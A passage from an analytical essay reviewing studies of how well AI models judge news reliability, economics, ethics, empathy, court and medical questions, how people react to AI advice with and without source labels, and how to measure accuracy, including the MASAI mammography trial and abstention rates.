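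That figure alone doesn't show good judgement, since a machine that called every site unreliable would score 100% on it. Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35% of the sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, and GPT-4o mini rejected 32%. The models also wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable sites in the centre or on the left. Loru and colleagues think the models had probably learned to associate extremist language with misinformation, and then applied this too broadly to right-leaning journalism. They don't attribute the difference to partisan preference.

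To find out how the models reached their ratings, the researchers asked them for keywords. For unreliable sites, the models often explained the rating with words such as "misinformation" and "conspiracy", and picked out "trump", "biden" and "deep state" from the homepage. For reliable sites, two of the models often picked out "local news". Loru and colleagues think this suggests that models may rely on word associations instead of reasoning about the site, though they call the keywords indirect evidence.

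The keywords a model lists are poor evidence of how it reached its rating. "Misinformation" mostly restates the verdict. A model that had examined a site carefully might also list "trump", because many unreliable sites write about him. Models, like the stocking shoppers, can also be wrong about the reasons for their choices. To find out whether the word "trump" affected a rating, a researcher would need to remove it from the homepage and ask the model to rate the site again.

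Loru and colleagues ran a more drastic version of that test, in which they gave the models only the web address, without the homepage. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 when a model finds every site of the kind in question and raises no false alarms. Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's only from 0.79 to 0.77. GPT could apparently do nearly as well without reading the site, so it must have relied largely on what it already associated with the name.

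This is much better evidence than the keywords, but it doesn't show that the models were judging badly. A media expert could also rate a famous newspaper without opening it. The difference would matter for an unknown site, especially a propaganda site posing as a small-town paper. An expert who looked up the owner might discover this, while a model that treats "local news" as a good sign might rate the site too highly.

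Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models* also had people and models follow the same procedure, in which they chose criteria, opened pages from a news site and justified a rating. It found that the people relied on rhetoric, style and emotion, while the models relied on the site's structure and on words associated with reputation or ideology. This difference doesn't obviously count against the models. NewsGuard's experts don't rate a site by how it makes them feel, and a calm, well-written site can still publish invented stories. Neither set of cues is a substitute for checking whether the stories are true, so a model that became more like these participants would not necessarily become a better judge of news.

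### Where economists agree and where they divide

Economists can't look up the right answer to most policy questions, so researchers often use the profession's consensus instead. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) took 885 statements from a survey of leading economists that ran between 2011 and 2026. They asked 15 models to choose one of five answers to each, from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", and compared each choice with the economists' most common answer.

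The best models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5.2, matched the economists' answer exactly on about 64% of the statements. Grok 4.1 did worst, at 45%, although its self-rated confidence averaged 8.4 out of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched exactly on 59% but was within one step on 97%.

Matching the economists' most common answer can be too strict a test. The models chose "Strongly Agree" only 0.1% of the time, against the economists' 13.1%, so they missed nearly every statement on which it was the most common answer, even if they agreed with the statement. The one-step measure is too lenient, because a machine that answered "Agree" to everything would be within one step of about 82% of the economists' votes.

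Gürdal and Torul found that the models matched the economists less often on statements from after 2019, mainly because the economists were more divided or uncertain about them. Once they accounted for that, the effect of a statement's year shrank by about 74% and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the models' apparent expertise is often an illusion that depends on dense training data and fails where the data contain no single answer to repeat.

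This result doesn't establish much, because individual economists would also do worse on these statements. An economist picked at random has an 80% chance of giving the most common answer when 80% of economists give it, but only a 40% chance when 40% do. To show that the models are worse than economists at contested questions, the researchers would have to compare them with individual economists on the same statements. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge part of the problem when they warn that matching the most common answer is not the same as being right if only a bare plurality of economists gave it.

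More direct evidence about memorised answers comes from two older models. Gemini 1.5 Pro made noticeably larger errors on statements that appeared just after its training data ended, as would be expected if it had relied on answers it had already seen. Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant change. At least one of the models may therefore have relied on memorised answers, but the result doesn't support a general conclusion about language models. Most of the models also answered without the extended reasoning their developers offer, and using it might have improved the results.

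The findings on confidence matter more to someone who wants advice. The models rated their confidence at about 7.5 out of 10 on average, and the economists rated theirs at 5.8. The models answered "Uncertain" 12.5% of the time and the economists 21%. Another 18% of the economists' responses were abstentions or "no opinion", which the models could not choose.

If nearly all economists agree about a tariff, a model that repeats their view gives a government good advice, because that view is probably the best available guide to the truth. When economists are split, a model that confidently picks one side may be a good imitation of an individual economist. But an official who consulted only the model might not learn of the disagreement, which they would soon discover by consulting several economists. The most useful answer would be that economists are divided, with an explanation of why, and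 a model could not give it by choosing one of the five options.

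## How people respond to machine judgement, knowingly and unknowingly

Most people who ask a machine for advice can't compare it with the views of a panel of economists or retired judges, so they go by how the answer reads and what they know about its source. Experimenters can separate the two influences by hiding the source or giving a false one. Most of these experiments used older models, but their findings about the raters should stay valid longer than the ratings themselves.

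### Moral explanations with the source hidden

In a moral Turing test, judges try to tell a machine's moral reasoning from a person's. Colin Allen and colleagues, who proposed it, saw that a machine could fail by being noticeably better than the person, so they suggested a second version in which judges only say whose answers are more moral.

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) tested both versions with GPT-4. The researchers analysed responses from 286 of the 299 US adults who completed the survey. Each participant read ten pairs of short passages about why an action was or wasn't wrong, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best written by 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course. Nobody told the participants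 that a machine was involved, and only seven guessed.

Participants rated the writer of GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the student writer, and agreed more with GPT-4's passages. They saw no clear difference in compassion or bias. The preference for the machine was widespread but not overwhelming. On a scale where 10 means preferring the machine in all ten pairs and 0 means no overall preference, the median score was 1.4. Someone who chose the machine five times, the student four times and neither once would score 1.

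The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked which. The typical participant got seven out of ten right, and 80% were right more than half the time. GPT-4 had passed the second version of the test and failed the first. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that its better answers may have given it away, though participants mostly mentioned word choice and length. (GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324.)

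*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, argues that LLMs seem morally superior because of their wording. Aharoni and colleagues had corrected the grammar and removed phrases such as "in my opinion", but they left the vocabulary unchanged. The student wrote that the man had robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction, while GPT-4 called the robbery a "violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy". Both passages condemn the robbery for harming an innocent person, but GPT-4's sounds more like a textbook.

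The objection is plausible, but style and substance are hard to separate because naming the right at stake may be part of explaining the wrong well. The same editor could rewrite both passages in plain words to test how much of the preference remains. Even if some did, it would only show a preference for the machine over first-year students.

Pleasant manners may have a similar effect. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 758 young people, nearly all students, about asking chatbots for moral advice. Those who found chatbots likeable or intelligent also tended to find them more moral, and this didn't depend on thinking that chatbots had intentions. The survey can't show that likeability caused the moral rating, since respondents may have liked chatbots because the chatbots had given them good advice.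 But people often make this inference about each other, as when a patient assumes that a friendly doctor is careful.

### Agreeing less with a suspected machine

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) also asked participants to guess who had written each answer, and compared the guesses with how much participants agreed with the answers. The answers came from 30 people and from two models in the GPT-3.5 family, which were already old when participants read the answers in 2024. Some of the 60 scenarios were trivial, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the personal dilemmas, saving the five required doing something like pushing a man off a footbridge.

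Participants earned a small bonus for each correct guess. They identified the source 64% of the time when the machine was the older model and 71% when it was the newer one. The newer model was easier to spot, perhaps because it was more pedantic. It tended to repeat the question's wording ("it is not appropriate to...") and to use words like "additionally".

Participants agreed more with the human answers on trivial questions and more with the machine's on the personal dilemmas, though theidea that they preferred the machine's answers on dilemmas had statistically significant support only for the newer model. Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may value deliberate reasoning in hard cases, but participants may have agreed with the newer model simply because it gave the popular answer. The measure of agreement covered the yes-or-no verdict as well as the justification, and the newer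 model approved less often than the human respondents of harming one person to save others, which most people also reject.

Participants agreed less with answers they guessed a machine had written, whoever had actually written them. So in the hard dilemmas they could prefer the machine's answers even though they tended to credit people with the answers they liked. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias and compare it to people's favouritism towards their own group.

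That may be right, but participants formed these beliefs from the same text they were agreeing or disagreeing with, rather than having them assigned by the researchers. Their agreement or disagreement could therefore have shaped their beliefs instead. Someone who found a justification cold might have concluded that a machine wrote it. Some of the results fit this reading. Words such as "lives" and "save" went with disagreement, and in one set of answers they also led participants to suspect a machine, although neither model was more willing than people to sacrifice one person for several.

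In that set, the researchers had used a model to "humanise" the older model's answers by shortening and simplifying them and adding typing errors. For the personal dilemmas, participants then identified the source less than 60% of the time and no longer preferred the machine's answers. They still agreed less with answers they thought came from a machine, and they still treated typing errors as a sign of a human author, though the errors were now about as common in the machine's answers.

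### The machine and the ethics columnist

Telling participants the source, instead of letting them guess, avoids the problem of which came first. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, did this with The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. They had GPT-4 answer 20 questions published after its release, so that it could not have memorised Appiah's replies, and gave it one of his replies to imitate, to reduce differences in style.

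In a first study, 17 experts (academics and clergy), 69 MBA students and 100 people recruited online judged advice from Appiah and GPT-4 without knowing who had written it. Those who rated single pieces of advice found Appiah's and GPT-4's about equally useful. Those who chose between the two picked GPT-4's 57% of the time (59.6% for the online group, 55.5% for the experts and 51.3% for the MBA students). Only the online group's preference was statistically significant, and only 11 experts made these choices. The study is reasonable evidence that laypeople liked GPT-4's advice at least as much as Appiah's, but weak evidence about what ethicists would prefer.

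Danica Dillion and colleagues got a stronger result with GPT-4o. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder reports that the comparison covered 50 dilemmas and that the two sets of advice did not differ significantly in nuance. Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns.

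The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that someone reading quickly might reject an answer that Appiah had thought about long and earnestly. He saw no reason to think that the average of such reactions is more reliable than Appiah's judgement. This is a serious problem for both studies, because neither had correct answers to check the advice against. If readers preferred GPT-4's advice, it was either better or more persuasive, and the ratings can't show which. Terwiesch largely accepts this, and Scientific American quotes him as saying that a persuasive person could also convince him that their ethical advice is good. Volokh's panel of retired judges has the same problem.

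In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people recruited online into three groups:

| What the group saw | What they were asked | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, truthfully labelled | Which was more useful | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, unlabelled | Which was more useful | 53.7% |

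The rise from 27% to 47% suggests that people lose much of their distrust once they read the advice, but the researchers acknowledge that the question also changed. A reader can find ChatGPT's answer more useful and still prefer to take a dilemma about a cheating spouse to a person.

The last two groups answered the same question about the same advice, so the labels must have caused the difference of about seven percentage points between them. One possible reason is dislike of AI. Another is that the labels also revealed that the other adviser was a human expert, and some readers may have moved towards the expert without thinking any less of the machine. A researcher could separate these explanations by labelling only one piece of advice at a time.

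### Sympathy under two labels

Labels may matter more when people want comfort than when they want advice. Without labels, machines do well at comforting. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reviews eight studies that measured empathy and found models generally at least as empathetic as doctors, with one exception. In the best-known study, clinicians read replies to 195 medical questions from an online forum. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. But ChatGPT's replies were much longer, and doctors answering strangers' questions on a forum may not be trying to console them.

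*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* reports an experiment that separately varied who wrote a reply, ChatGPT or a doctor, and who participants were told had written it. ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.25 for empathy and the doctors' 2.60, a standardised difference of 0.56, which researchers usually call medium. In the full comparison, the real source and the stated source each had a large effect. People gave higher ratings to replies they believed a doctor had written, and this belief raised ratings about as much for doctors' replies as for ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's replies received the highest ratings when they were labelled as a doctor's.

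The same pattern appears when the wording is identical. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* summarises nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, with 6,282 participants in all, in which people found the same AI-written replies more empathic and supportive when the researchers attributed them to humans.

The effect of knowing that AI wrote a reply depends partly on who is rating it. Onlookers have preferred AI replies even when the source was labelled, but people who receive a reply to their own problem may respond differently. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which recipients felt more heard when AI had written the reply, but less heard when they believed it had. With truthful labels, the two effects cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by AI and humans.

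*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which people chose between empathic replies from humans and from AI. In the first, participants imagined painful situations, such as arriving to tell their father how much they loved him and finding that he had died in his sleep. They then took a reply from one of two correctly marked decks, "HUMAN" or "AI". The last study used participants' own experiences. Across the four studies, people chose human replies more often but rated the AI replies they chose higher than the human ones.

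In the first study, the human replies came from five undergraduate research assistants, who may not be very good at consoling people. The third study used replies that had scored highly for empathy or came from trained crisis responders, so poor human replies can't be the whole explanation. The ratings also call for caution because participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so those who already liked AI probably gave a disproportionate share of its ratings.

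The two preferences are compatible, although Wenger and colleagues call their result a paradox. Someone can think a bakery makes better cakes than their sister does and still want their sister to make the birthday cake.

### Prejudice, or something missing

When people rate the same words lower because they are labelled as a machine's, whether this is prejudice depends on what they are rating. "I'm so sorry about your father" is partly a claim about the sender. If a machine sent it, and the machine feels nothing, the claim is false, and a reader who gives it a lower score for compassion has corrected a mistake. If the reader also decides that the message shows a poorer grasp of what happened, that looks more like prejudice, because the words show the same grasp as before. Many of these experiments collect both kinds of rating, and researchers could learn a good deal by checking which ratings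 fall most.

There is some evidence that readers care what a message shows about its sender. Wenger and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI wrote all the replies but some were labelled as human. The more people suspected that the human had used AI to edit a human-labelled reply, the less empathetic they found it. They still thought a person had chosen to send the message, but perhaps they thought that person had given it less time and attention, which are fairly good signs of caring.

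*Calibrating trust* also cites a philosophical analysis by Kreitmair, which separates empathic expression from mutual recognition and from the responsibilities of a clinical relationship. Without those responsibilities, the patient loses something practical as well as emotional. When a doctor writes to the patient with back pain, "Call me if your leg goes numb", she takes on an obligation to answer. If a program writes the same sentence, nobody is obliged to answer unless the clinic has arranged for someone to pick up the phone.

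In contrast, *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that the value of empathy can't depend only on the recipient's attitude, because a parent's empathy is valuable even if the child doesn't believe it is genuine. This is a good argument against treating the label effect as proof that a machine's sympathy is worthless, since people's attitudes to machines could be mistaken and could change. It is an equally good argument against treating high blind ratings as proof that the sympathy has value, since a patient can be wrong about a chatbot presented as a doctor, just as a child can be wrong about a loving parent.

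There seems to be less reason to discount moral advice from a machine, because "tell your sister the truth" is equally good advice whoever gives it. But someone who can't fully assess an argument may sensibly consider the adviser's record. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, one participant wrote of a robot adviser, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." Others agreed with the robot's suggestion but gave it no credit for moral reasoning, or treated it only as a source of information. Their caution was reasonable if they knew nothing about the quality of the robot's past advice. Ignoring a long record of good advice would be much harder to defend.

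### Having a day in robot court

In court, people also care about whether the procedure was fair. The legal scholars Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia studied this in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), which reports two experiments on how fair ordinary people find proceedings before human and AI judges. People found the human judges fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing, and when people could understand its decision. In some circumstances they considered the AI court no less fair than a human one. (Whether this closes the gap depends on the comparison, because a human court can offer hearings and clear decisions too.)

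The gap seemed to come mostly from doubts about whether the AI judge would reach an accurate result and consider the case thoroughly. Doubts about whether the parties could have their say, or whether the judge understood their point of view, seemed to matter less. This is a problem for those who argue that a human hearing is a matter of dignity, if they think most people share their reason. Seeing an AI judge's record could change the mind of someone who expects it to be careless, but would give someone who objects on grounds of dignity no reason to change theirs.

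A hearing makes an AI judge seem fairer, which is slightly worrying because a hearing can be a pure formality. A court could let a tenant speak for twenty minutes and then give the program only the written papers, and the tenant might still leave feeling well treated. That feeling is justified only if the tenant's testimony could have changed the ruling, which the court could check by running the case again with different testimony.

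People may also behave differently in front of a machine. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* finds that people are less generous towards artificial partners than human ones, and engage less morally with them, for example by feeling less guilt. Most of this evidence comes from tasks like sharing money in games, so it may not carry over to courts. If it did, witnesses might lie more readily to an AI judge, which would make its rulings worse even though its ability to judge hadn't changed.

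### Visible reasoning and deference

Many AI products now show users a model's chain of thought, or brief notes such as "analysing" or "evaluating". The displayed text is often a summary written by a smaller model. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that these displays encourage people to let the machine judge for them.

In Lack and colleagues' account, people defer to a machine when two conditions are met. First, its visible steps make it look like something that reasons, so handing it a judgement makes sense. Second, people believe that it knows more than they do, which is easy to believe because computers have a reputation for precision. Seeming to think is not enough, since most of us would not ask a random person to calculate a drug dose. Lack and colleagues add that users may then generalise too far, for example from a program's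 skill at detecting pneumonia to diagnosis in general.

Their argument is mainly conceptual, but they cite experiments with clinicians. In one, an AI system gave explanations that contradicted known medical facts, and some participants decided that "the model must know something I don't". In another, on skin conditions, laypeople who saw explanations were the least able to check them and relied too readily on the AI's advice, while experienced doctors were better at resisting it when it was wrong.

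More reliance isn't always bad. Suppose a machine gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Users who see only its verdicts follow 70% of both the right and the wrong ones, or 56 right and 14 wrong. Users who also see its reasoning follow 90% of each, or 72 right and 18 wrong. They may well be better off, since most of the extra advice they follow is good, but they are no better at spotting mistakes. On harder cases, where only 50 of the 100 recommendations are right, they will follow 45 wrong ones, instead of the 35 they would follow if they saw only the verdicts.

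Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for reasons, which seems too strong. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanation can help others predict what it will do in a similar case, and a tenant who receives no reasons has little to appeal against. Some of the clinical evidence also concerns other kinds of explanation, so written reasoning might work differently. Lack and colleagues make a more useful proposal, that explanations should help people reject wrong answers. They say nobody has yet shown that explanations do this. A developer could test it by giving users a mixture of right and wrong advice, with and without the reasoning.

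### Why the source still needs a label

People rely more on advice that sounds convincing, but this benefits them only if convincing advice also tends to be right. Someone can often find out whether advice was right in medicine, but nobody could in the ethics experiments, so high ratings from people who didn't know the source are a weak argument for hiding it.

Meincke and colleagues worry that disclosing the source too early could put people off good advice. They suggest that organisations might present AI and human recommendations together and let people consider the arguments before learning who wrote them, though they recognise that this raises questions about manipulation. This seems acceptable when readers can assess the argument for themselves, as long as they learn the source before they act. Delaying disclosure would be a poor way to handle sympathy, because someone who took comfort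 from a letter and later learns that a program wrote it may feel that the comfort depended on a mistake.

People can't be expected to work out whether advice came from a person or a machine. In some of Garcia and colleagues' dilemmas, participants' accuracy was close to chance once a model had shortened and simplified the machine's answers and added a few typing errors, even though participants had been warned about machines and were paid for correct answers. Whoever provides the advice therefore has to disclose its source. Without disclosure, people also lose a choice they seem to want, since Wenger and colleagues' participants usually picked the human reply when they could.

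Patients would probably give their highest ratings to chatbot replies signed by a doctor, so a clinic may be tempted to send them. If patients found out, they might start to doubt every warm message from the clinic, including those that a doctor wrote. Honest labels therefore protect the value of human messages as well as the patients who receive machine ones. The patient with back pain couldn't tell from "Written with AI" whether any doctor had seen the reply, but would know whom to call if the label said "A program drafted this, and Dr Shah read your message and checked the advice."

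## How good is good enough for those who rely on it

Patients can learn from a label that a program drafted their advice and a doctor checked it, but they also need to know whether the advice is good enough to act on. A single accuracy figure can't settle that, because the answer also depends on whom the testers compared the machine with, whether it did well on patients like them, how much harm its mistakes do, and who suffers it.

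### Average doctors, the best doctor and no doctor

Suppose a machine gives bad advice to 4% of patients with back pain, an average doctor to 5%, and the best specialist in the country to 2%. The machine passes Volokh's test, which compares it with the human average. That is a sensible standard for a health service, because most of its patients would otherwise see a fairly ordinary doctor. But a patient who can see the best specialist should compare the machine with her instead, because she gives bad advice half as often as it does.

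The human average can also be low. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, cites an estimate that diagnostic errors affect about 5% of US outpatients, or 12 million adults a year.

Some people have no doctor to compare the machine with. Sánchez describes a trial of a program that checks people with diabetes for retinopathy, an eye disease diabetes can cause. Among 900 people, the program caught 87.2% of those who had the disease and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't, with no specialist checking its work. In a town where 1,000 people have diabetes and 200 of them have retinopathy, a program with those rates would find about 174 cases, miss 26, and send 74 healthy people for further tests. The town would do worse with the program than with an eye specialist who would have found 190 cases, but if nobody would have looked, the program would give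 174 people a chance of treatment. The other 26 might be worse off than if they had not been screened, because a clear result could lead them to ignore blurred vision later.

Overwork can lower the human standard further. Hasday describes the US Board of Immigration Appeals, where no more than 23 members decide nearly 30,000 appeals a year, or about five each per working day. In 2005 a federal appeals court said that it had reversed the Board, at least in part, in 40% of cases over the past year. Hasday thinks machines could well prove more accurate than the Board's members. But beating people who have an hour and a half for each appeal doesn't show that a machine would beat people who had a day. The government could hire more of them, so someone facing deportation could reasonably ask for that comparison too. (Hasday adds that machines might take over some of the appeals, which would give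 the human members more time for the rest.)

### Who gets the errors

Suppose a health service must choose between doctors and a machine for 100,000 patients, of whom 10,000 belong to a minority that describes its symptoms in an unfamiliar dialect. The doctors are wrong about 5% of patients in both groups. The machine is wrong about 2% of the majority and 22% of the minority.

| Patients | Doctors' errors | Machine's errors |
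|---|---|---|
| Majority (90,000) | 4,500 | 1,800 |
| Minority (10,000) | 500 | 2,200 |
| Total | 5,000 | 4,000 |

The machine makes 1,000 fewer errors overall, but it makes more than four times as many errors on minority patients as the doctors do. Someone who cared only about the total would choose the machine. Minority patients would then, without being asked, bear a much greater risk so that other people could have a smaller one.

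The health service may not have to make that choice. If it can tell which patients speak the dialect, it can send them to doctors and let the machine advise everyone else. That would lead to 1,800 + 500 = 2,300 errors, compared with 4,000 if the machine advised everyone and 5,000 if doctors did. But to discover this option, somebody has to think of grouping patients by dialect and break down the test results that way.

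The totals also don't measure how serious the errors are. If missed emergencies made up a tenth of the doctors' errors and a fifth of the machine's, the doctors would put 500 patients in danger and the machine 800, even though the machine made fewer errors in all.

Hospitals can be in the same position as the minority. Sánchez cites outside researchers who tested a program that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the program assigned the higher risk to the patient who developed it about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sánchez also looked for studies in Latin America, where hospitals usually import such programs without testing them on local patients, and found none that met the review's criteria.

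### Asking one model twice

A patient who doubts a machine's advice can ask the machine again, but this is usually a weaker check than asking a second doctor when they doubt the first.

Suppose that when one doctor is wrong, a second doctor who hasn't heard the first opinion makes the same mistake one time in five. Of the same 100,000 patients, 5,000 get bad advice from the first doctor, and 1,000 of those hear it again from the second. The other 4,000 hear two different opinions, so they know that at least one is wrong. Now suppose that the machine repeats its mistake nine times out of ten when asked again. Of the 4,000 patients it misleads, 3,600 get the same bad advice twice. The machine is more accurate than a doctor, but patients who check its advice by asking it again are more likely to end up confident in a wrong answer than patients who ask a second doctor.

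These proportions are invented, but there is good reason to expect such a difference. The two doctors had different teachers and have seen different patients, whereas the machine uses the same weights both times. Asking in different words may help a little. Asking another company's model should help more, although companies train their models on much of the same text. The same problem arises across a population. Hasday notes that if Major League Baseball programmed its robot umpire badly, the mistake would do far more damage than one human umpire's, since it could affect every game.

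The best second opinion on a machine's advice may therefore come from someone less accurate than the machine, as long as that person makes different mistakes. If doctors repeated only a fifth of the machine's errors, 800 patients would get the same bad advice from both, fewer than if they had consulted two doctors. This works only if the doctors reach their own judgement before they see the machine's advice.

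### A trial of AI in breast screening

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists have long read each mammogram. In a large trial called MASAI, researchers tested whether AI could replace some of that work. It was a non-inferiority trial, so they needed to show only that screening with AI was not much worse, rather than that it was better.

No trial can prove that two methods are exactly equal, because a larger trial might always reveal a small difference. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers therefore decide beforehand how much worse the new method can be and still be acceptable. The new method passes if the results show, with reasonable confidence, that it is worse by no more than this margin.

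*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women, between April 2021 and December 2022, to either the usual screening by two radiologists or screening with AI. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and helped radiologists spot possible cancers. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

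The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88. The margin was 20%, so the AI group would pass if the 95% confidence interval for the ratio stayed below 1.20. The interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI group passed narrowly.

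The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AusDoc's headline overstates this by saying that AI cuts them by 12%, since a difference of that size could easily be chance. The evidence that AI helped comes from other outcomes. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both. The improvement held across ages and levels of breast density, so the average doesn't seem to hide a large loss for one of those groups. AI also cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. However, Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). Some of the extra cancers may have been of that kind.

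Statistics can't determine how large the margin should be. A margin of 20% means accepting up to about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women. That might be reasonable if the time radiologists saved went into treating patients sooner, but much less so if the only benefit were a smaller wage bill, because the women bearing the risk wouldn't get the savings.

Margins can also add up. If a hospital compared each new version of a program only with the version before it, four versions in a row could each miss just under 20% more cancers and still pass, roughly doubling the rate of missed cancers. Developers replace AI models often enough for this to matter, so hospitals should keep comparing new versions with the original standard.

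MASAI provides little evidence about AI working alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes a trial that did test this, ScreenTrustCAD. One radiologist working with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found about 2% fewer. Both results were non-inferior. In a Korean study, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. The review averages the results of these trials but advises against using the average, because the trials were designed to answer different questions. A clinic with only one radiologist would learn more from the Korean study than from MASAI.

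### Measuring accuracy without ground truth

A cancer that screening misses often becomes apparent within a few years, which gives researchers a ground truth, an independent standard of correctness that courts usually lack.

Bail seems to be an exception. Judges are supposed to release defendants who are unlikely to flee or endanger anyone, and researchers can count what happens next. Hasday cites an analysis that found an algorithm could reduce crime by 14.4% to 24.7% while jailing the same proportion of defendants as judges did. Critics reply that the researchers counted the wrong things. A defendant who misses a hearing because a child is ill has not fled, and the number of arrests in a neighbourhood depends partly on how heavily the police patrol it. Others think that reducing racial disparities is an equally important aim of bail hearings. So even here, people would have to agree on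 what bail is for before they could agree on whether the algorithm or the judges were more accurate.

Hasday proposes comparing how often appeal judges agree with machines and with human judges. This is fair only if the court assigns cases to machines and human judges at random, and the result depends on which rulings reach the appeal judges. In the immigration system, people appeal to a federal court against about one in four of the Board's decisions, and those are unlikely to be typical. Hasday suggests solving this problem by creating a new court to review a random sample of human and machine decisions. Hasday would also treat a low rate of appeals as a sign of accuracy, but this is riskier because losing parties might give up if the machine's opinion seemed unanswerable or they had run out of money.

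Alternatively, a machine could predict how each qualified judge would rule and adopt the majority's decision. Hasday thinks this could be more accurate than a single judge, for the same reason that a majority vote can be, but it is surprisingly hard to say what the majority's decision is. Suppose two judges would each grant a motion with a probability of two-thirds, and a third judge would certainly refuse it. If the machine counts each judge's likelier vote, the motion wins by two to one. But if the court assigned the case to one of the three at random, the chance of refusal would be

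(1/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 1) = 5/9

so the motion would probably fail. Two reasonable ways of copying the same judges lead to opposite rulings.

It is easier to show that a machine makes mistakes than to show that it is right. Suppose a court has a machine decide 1,000 cases twice, reversing the order of the parties' briefs the second time, and the result changes in 60 of them. If each case has only one right result, at least one of the two rulings in each of those 60 cases was wrong, whoever should have won. That makes at least 60 errors in 2,000 rulings, or 3%. The true rate could be far higher, because this test misses any case the machine gets wrong both times, as it would if it always ruled for landlords and the tenant should have won.

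### Saying "I don't know"

A fallible expert is safer to rely on if they admit when a question is beyond them. A doctor who says "I'm not sure, so let's ask a neurologist" may know no more than one who guesses, but their patient is better off.

The research firm Artificial Analysis tests this with difficult factual questions in fields such as health and law. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) calculates a "hallucination rate", which is really a rate of guessing:

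wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of holding back when it fails to give a correct one. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest of all the models tested.

The models that know most are not always the ones that guess least. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, 68%. The firm also publishes a net score, which adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Fable's was 46 and Carbon's was 54. These figures imply roughly the following results per 100 questions:

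| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 |

Someone who switched from Carbon to Fable would get about nine more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. Switching would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did at most about half as much harm as a correct one did good. It might suit someone looking for ideas to check later, but it would hardly suit a patient asking about a drug dose.

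Even a net score may not match what a user needs, because it subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one. Under that scoring, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer did nine times as much harm as a correct one did good, the model should answer only when it was more than 90% sure. A low guessing rate isn't enough either, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. The value of an "I don't know" also depends on whether the user has anyone else to ask.

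Models have improved at this. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, the best models scored just above zero, meaning they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones. The current version is harder because the firm has removed questions that nearly every model could answer.

### Over-reliance and loss of skill

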